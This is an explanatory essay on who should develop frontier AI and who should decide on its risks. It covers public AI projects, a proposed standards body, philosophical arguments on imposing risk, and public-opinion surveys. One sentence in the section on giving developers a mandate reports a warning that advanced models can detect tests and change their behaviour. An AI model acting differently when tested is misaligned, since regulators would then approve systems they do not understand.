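In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the narrower question of whether Western countries should merge their AI projects into one. They leaned against it, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. They were also unsure how a merger would affect the race with China. The West might gain a longer lead and use it to be careful, or China might speed up in response.

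How many projects there should be depends largely on which catastrophe seems more likely. Having few makes sense if the main fear is an accident, but several would be better if it is a seizure of power. One possible compromise is to follow CERN's two detectors, with competing teams working for one organisation under the same safety limits. This would protect against scientific mistakes much better than against a government that wanted to misuse the results.

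### What governments have built so far

By late 2026, no public laboratory was known to be training frontier models. Existing public projects are much smaller, and most have other aims.

| Project | Money | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European AI gigafactories | A planned €20 billion fund, public and private | Four or five large computing centres |
| RAISE, a European research programme | €107 million for its pilot phase | AI for science and research into AI |
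| Swiss AI Initiative | A grant of 20 million Swiss francs, plus supercomputer time | Open models, including Apertus |
| US Genesis Mission | $320 million in first investments | AI for science at the national laboratories |
| OpenAI, for comparison | About $50 billion in 2026 | Computing power |

When the European Commission announced its fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025, it compared the plan to a CERN for AI. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, which companies and researchers could use. That would give Europe more computing power, but it would not create a shared laboratory with the authority to decide how fast AI is developed. The whole fund, spread over several years, is less than half of what OpenAI has committed to computing in a single year.

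The Swiss model Apertus comes closest to the scientific ideal. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released its weights, code and training-data documentation in September 2025, so other researchers can examine how they made it. Training its larger version took only about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Apertus shows that public researchers can build a useful model completely in the open, though they could do so safely because it was far behind the frontier.

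President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is connecting the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories to speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials. The mission's first investments would cover a little over two days of OpenAI's computing commitments. The department has signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the government is using the companies' models for science rather than offering an alternative to them.

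### Reviewers without a laboratory

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a cheaper option: an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers and is funded by them (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*). The new body would test frontier models, at first voluntarily and later by law, and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

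In his essay setting out the plan, Hassabis wrote that progress at the frontier was "outpacing our understanding", according to Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written*. The standards body would decide which models count as frontier and update the tests as the models improve. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Altman called the proposal thoughtful.

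The plan keeps the independent reviewers of a scientific project, but companies still do the work and remain in a commercial race. It could start much sooner than a CERN for AI, and a slowdown backed by law would avoid most of the antitrust problems of a private agreement. But a body that depends on the industry for money and expertise may become too close to it. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the fraud exposed in 2008.

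According to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026), Hassabis has compared the body's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency and wants the body to be able to intervene when a model shows dangerous capabilities. The agency's inspectors can report a violation but cannot shut down a reactor. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb four years later.

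## Who counts as the right developer, and who decides?

A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could tell the public how dangerous a model is, but somebody would still have to decide whether the public should bear that danger. At present, developers mostly make that decision themselves. The people they endanger did not choose OpenAI's directors or the founders who hold most of the votes at Anthropic. Even a developer that sincerely intends to benefit these people does not have their permission.

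A nonprofit with no investors and an honest, highly skilled staff could build a system that they expect to save ten million lives. Suppose they also think, correctly, that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. That risk comes to eight million deaths on average, so they expect to save two million more people than they kill. Even so, it is not obvious that they would be justified in launching it.

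### Exposing other people to a risk

Risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total expected harm, and that standard would allow the nonprofit to launch. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) rejects the standard because it lets benefits to one person justify endangering another.

Hansson gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause fewer deaths on average, 0.9 compared with 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

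Hansson also doubts that averages are a good guide to very large disasters. People defend averages by arguing that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, as they do with road accidents. But they cannot even out after a nuclear war or after an AI kills everyone.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. This right can't be absolute, since every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. Requiring everyone's actual consent wouldn't work either, because each person could veto everyone else's car or coal fire. He concludes that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, she accepts the danger from other people's cars because she may drive too, and the fumes from a factory whose products she never buys because somebody else lives next to the factory that makes the things she does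 buy.

On this view, it matters who gets the nonprofit's treatments. If they reached everyone equally, each person would have a 1 in 800 chance of rescue and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and would benefit overall. If only the richest billion could afford them, each of them would have a 1 in 100 chance of rescue, while the other seven billion would face the same risk of death with no chance of rescue. Even a small gain for everyone might not be enough. Hansson objects to a society in which workers in dangerous jobs are barely better off than they would be outside it, while a protected class gains a great deal.

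A nonprofit can meet this condition more easily than a company because it can give its discoveries away. It could also point out that Hansson's rule covers the whole system of technology rather than a single launch, and that nearly everyone alive has gained from vaccines and fertiliser. That is a good reply for ordinary risks, but it is weaker for a risk that could end the system whose benefits are supposed to compensate for it.

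Hansson's rule doesn't settle who should judge whether the terms are fair, and it doesn't require anyone to ask the people at risk. But he warns against simply trusting experts. He argues that, for an outsider, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. The imaginary nonprofit has the odds right, but the public would have no way to know that.

### The benevolent master

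Suppose the nonprofit decides not to launch, out of concern for the public. Some philosophers would say something is still wrong, because the nonprofit had the power to launch. They are called republicans, after a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop this view. He thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, whether or not anybody uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. He is better off than a slave with a cruel master, but he isn't free, because his master could start whipping him tomorrow. Solving this problem requires reducing the master's power or the slave's dependence on him, not just making the master kinder.

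If Pettit is right, finding more virtuous people to run AI laboratories is the wrong remedy. A laboratory that can impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of death on everyone seems to have a great deal of power over them, even if it doesn't rule them or give them orders. It deliberately exposes people to that risk, even if it doesn't intend an accident.

Republican theorists disagree about what would bring such power under control. Some think it is enough for reliable, widely known rules to limit it, even when circumstances change. Others think the people affected must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but he is following her instructions.

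Anthropic's safety policy fails both tests. Although the policy was public, the company wrote it and could drop its promise to pause without asking anyone outside. A nonprofit with the same freedom would also fail, while an ordinary company under a strict licensing law might pass.

Other things matter besides freedom from such power. Parents have a lot of power over small children, and few people would want to abolish it. According to the encyclopedia, most people would also not want to live under rules that covered every detail of their lives, however fairly officials applied them. A patient whom the nonprofit's system could cure may care more about the cure than about who authorised it.

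### Private will and public decisions

In *The Privatized State* (2024), a reply to critics of her book of the same name, University of Chicago political theorist Chiara Cordelli argues that people who depend on a philanthropist aren't free, even though the philanthropist only adds to their options. This is because their plans depend on the will of a private person who answers to nobody. Having ten benefactors would make it easier to escape abuse, but they would still depend on somebody's private will.

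If Cordelli is right, humanity would be no freer with ten well-meaning AI nonprofits than with one. A decision made by public officials is not necessarily a public decision either. Cordelli imagines lawmakers whom citizens have told to create 1,000 jobs. They pass a suitable law, but only because wealthy donors have promised them favours. The citizens get what they asked for, but she thinks the lawmakers have carried out the donors' will.

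Cordelli's argument is mainly about governments that hand their work to private organisations. Elena Icardi, one of her critics, describes the authority in question as the power to make decisions that shape citizens' rights and duties. No government gave the imaginary nonprofit its task, so the argument applies only if choosing how much danger everyone should face is a public decision. It probably is, since governments already make that choice for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

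Cordelli might let the nonprofit continue its work. She thinks private organisations that already do public work may continue temporarily if they are committed to ending the arrangement. By analogy, the nonprofit could ask for a regulator with the power to forbid its launches.

Followers of the philosopher John Locke, as Volokh (2026) describes them, think that either a public or a private body can in principle perform any function, and that the choice depends on which would do it better. On this view, the nonprofit might be the right developer simply because it is the most careful. Pietro Maffettone, another of Cordelli's critics, worries that giving citizens more oversight of officials could make people's lives considerably worse. Cordelli replies that most people would still choose a democracy over an enlightened dictator who made better decisions.

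That reply is convincing for ordinary laws, which voters can repeal if they turn out badly, but less so when a bad decision could kill everyone. If the nonprofit were certain to be ten times safer than a government laboratory, few people would insist that the government develop the technology. But nobody can be certain of that beforehand, and every developer believes it is the careful one. Someone independent has to compare the developers, so competence alone can't settle who should decide.

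### Founders and scientists

Founders with a mission have a reasonable claim to decide. They know the technology well, many worried about its dangers before governments did, and some have turned down money for the sake of safety. But somebody has to interpret the mission. Curing diseases sooner, avoiding extinction and preventing a concentration of power would all benefit humanity, and these goals can require opposite decisions about whether to launch a technology. OpenAI's founders and early staff disagreed so badly that some of them now run rival companies.

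In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Erman and Furendal consider whether companies could make AI governance more democratic. They think companies may strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. For example, the public can't vote out a company, even if it publishes its test results and explains its reasons.

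Scientists understand the dangers best and often have less money at stake, and the biologists who paused their work in 1974 showed that scientists can restrain themselves. Their knowledge covers only part of the decision, though. A physicist may be able to calculate that an experiment has a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth, but she has no special knowledge of whether a discovery is worth that risk, or whether people who will never hear of the discovery should share that risk.

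Scientists also tend to value discoveries more than other people do. The flu researchers who made H5N1 easier to spread may have been right that the knowledge was worth the risk, but most of the people who would have caught the virus had no say.

### Elected governments

An elected government has the authority to make decisions that bind people who disagree with it, and voters can remove it. It can also force other developers to stop, which no founder or scientist can do.

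A government's authority is weaker when the work is secret. Voters can't object to a programme they don't know about, and unelected civil servants may make most of the choices. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by officials raises problems of legitimacy similar to those she finds in private organisations. A public AI laboratory would therefore need more than a minister's approval. At a minimum, the legislature would have to know what the laboratory was building and be able to stop it.

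A government is also the developer with the most power to turn AI on its own citizens. It already has police, courts and an army, and powerful AI could make it less dependent on the people who staff them. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but an obedient AI would follow the order. An elected leader who controlled such a system might be able to stay in power without facing another fair election.

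Even a well-behaved government represents only one country. An American president answers to voters who make up less than 4% of the people at risk. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. Cordelli's argument applies here too, because a launch approved by Congress would still subject a farmer in Kenya to someone else's will.

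### Shareholders, workers and the commons

People can buy shares in a foreign company more easily than they can become citizens of its country, and Bostrom's open global investment model relies on this. But votes usually go with shares, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all shares held by American households. A shareholder also accepts the company's risks only for herself, not for her neighbours.

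Griffin (2025) argues in *Who should control AI?* that the employees should have control. She points out that staff understand the technology and are often the first to report wrongdoing, as they did at the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos.

Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers living cells, adopted such a system when it went public in 2021. Its employees can convert their shares into a class with ten votes each, but they lose the extra votes if they leave or sell. If all other shares have one vote each, employees have a majority once they own more than about 9.1% of the company. Employees of the delivery company UPS own about 15% of its shares under a similar system and have 64% of the votes. At Ginkgo, the founders own most of the employees' shares, so for now the system mostly gives control to them rather than to the wider workforce.

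Griffin counts the 2023 revolt at OpenAI as a case of staff holding a board to account. But those employees were about to sell valuable shares, which is one reason outsiders might not want them to decide alone. The 1,200 AI workers who asked for help to slow down in July 2026 better support her view. Still, a few thousand well-paid engineers have no more right than their managers to decide what risks everyone else faces.

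*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that a community manages together. O'Neill and colleagues blame much of the danger on an economy that pursues endless growth. They want developers to aim for systems that are good enough, not the best possible, and to favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own.

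Those aims would remove part of the reason to rush. Common ownership would not do this by itself, since citizens who received a yearly payment from AI profits might also vote for speed. In communities that manage fisheries or forests well, members can usually watch each other and punish anyone who takes too much, but humanity has no body that can do this for AI.

### Nobody yet

If none of these candidates has the right to impose the risk, perhaps nobody should do so yet. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". The ban would not stop work on ordinary AI. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

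Under the two conditions, scientists would judge whether the technology was safe, and the public would judge whether they wanted it. The statement is too short to explain how to measure either judgment, or whether American buy-in would be enough if most Indians objected.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks a similar question, whether people should build general AI at all. It argues that researchers trying to make AI share human values take for granted that people should. It urges caution because general intelligence may do a species more harm than good in the long run. This argument is weak because humans are the only clear example so far, and engineers can design AI in ways that evolution could not shape people. The question is still a good one, whatever one thinks of the evolutionary argument.

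Opponents can reply that waiting also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who will die before a cure arrives. Hansson's approach gives some reason to treat these patients differently from people the technology would put at risk. He defends a right not to be endangered by others, which is not the same as a right to every benefit others could provide. The distinction may seem small to someone with a fatal illness.

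A ban also needs an enforcer, who would have to inspect data centres and stop developers in countries that had not agreed to it. Answering "nobody yet" therefore still requires an authority that people accept, though its task is simpler because forbidding a system takes less expertise than building one.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show whether the public trusts developers who claim to act on its behalf. That trust doesn't establish who has the right to build dangerous technology, because people may trust an organisation that doesn't deserve it.

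In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the best interests of the public (*Artificial intelligence*, 2019). About half had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). The figure was 44% for the best-known technology companies, and nonprofits were also slightly below researchers and the military. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten people having no confidence in it.

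Zhang and Dafoe's survey used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit, so being a nonprofit seems to have earned OpenAI little extra trust. People also trusted companies and nongovernmental organisations more than governments to manage AI. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the survey, the average respondent did not have even a fair amount of confidence in any organisation. But few people in 2018 had used anything like ChatGPT, so many respondents may have been guessing.

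Later polls have asked different questions, so they don't show clearly how opinion has changed. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, or none ever. The institute campaigns for that position, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

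The most detailed recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, asking them to choose between invented proposals, shown in pairs, for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and was either national or international. Because these features varied at random, the results show how much each one affected people's choices.

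People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preferences for government and for international rules were only about a quarter as large, and varied by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | International or national? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
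| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |

The two countries that lead AI development are the two where people do not clearly favour international rules. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others but were keener on government control. Most AI executives and senior officials come from this group, so they may accept more risk than the public would.

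Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation, not about who should build AI. Someone could support strict public rules and still want a private company to develop it, as many people probably do. It is also unclear how far distrust of companies drives the demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used survey data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology firms.

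### Giving a developer a mandate

A private developer could gain some of the authority it lacks if outsiders could block a launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, already has this power over medical devices. By early 2025 it had approved more than 1,250 devices that use AI, most of them made by private companies. The FDA reviewed the evidence, published summaries of its decisions and could withdraw a device that proved dangerous.

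In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the FDA's system and five other arrangements for governing AI against standards from political theory. He judged the FDA's accountability strong. He was less impressed by Wisconsin's arrangement, under which judges may consult software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court restricted the software's use, but defendants still can't inspect the algorithm that helps decide their sentences.

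Across the six cases, Rost found that legitimacy and freedom from domination were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. If that is right, it is easier to give officials the power to shut a system down than to give the people affected a real say. He made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, so other researchers might rate some cases differently. He also warns that advanced models can detect tests and change their behaviour. If they do, an agency modelled on the FDA would be approving systems it did not understand.

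Lay people can take part in such decisions too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier gene-splicing experiments planned at Harvard and MIT, and appointed a panel of residents to study the danger. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, and none worked on gene splicing. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with stricter precautions than the federal government required, and the council made this advice law. However, the panel represented only Cambridge, and an escaped microbe could have spread beyond the city.

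AI developers have mostly consulted the public on how their models should behave. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to find democratic ways of deciding what rules its models should follow. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and used the result to train an experimental model. Neither company asked whether it should build more powerful systems. A writer in International Policy Digest called OpenAI's effort a step in the right direction but objected that such consultations are not binding.

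*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* suggests designing companies so that outsiders can challenge their decisions and the companies have to respond. Before a dangerous launch, a citizens' assembly could hear from the developer and its critics, then vote on the launch. Members chosen by lottery would resemble the public more closely than a board does, and would have no shares to protect. Ireland used such an assembly to consider its abortion law before voters decided the matter in a 2018 referendum. An AI company could promise to obey an assembly's verdict, but it could ignore one it disliked unless a law or its charter bound it.

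Consent from other countries is the hardest to obtain. In August 2025 the United Nations created a regular dialogue between governments on AI and a panel of 40 scientists to study it, but both can only advise. Governments could demand more, as Australia and New Zealand did in 1973 when they took France to the International Court of Justice over fallout from French nuclear tests drifting across the Pacific. The court ordered France to avoid spreading fallout over either country while the case was pending, but France refused to take part and continued testing. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. The court then ended the case, ruling that France's public promise was legally binding.

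An AI company can get out of a promise to the public more easily. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
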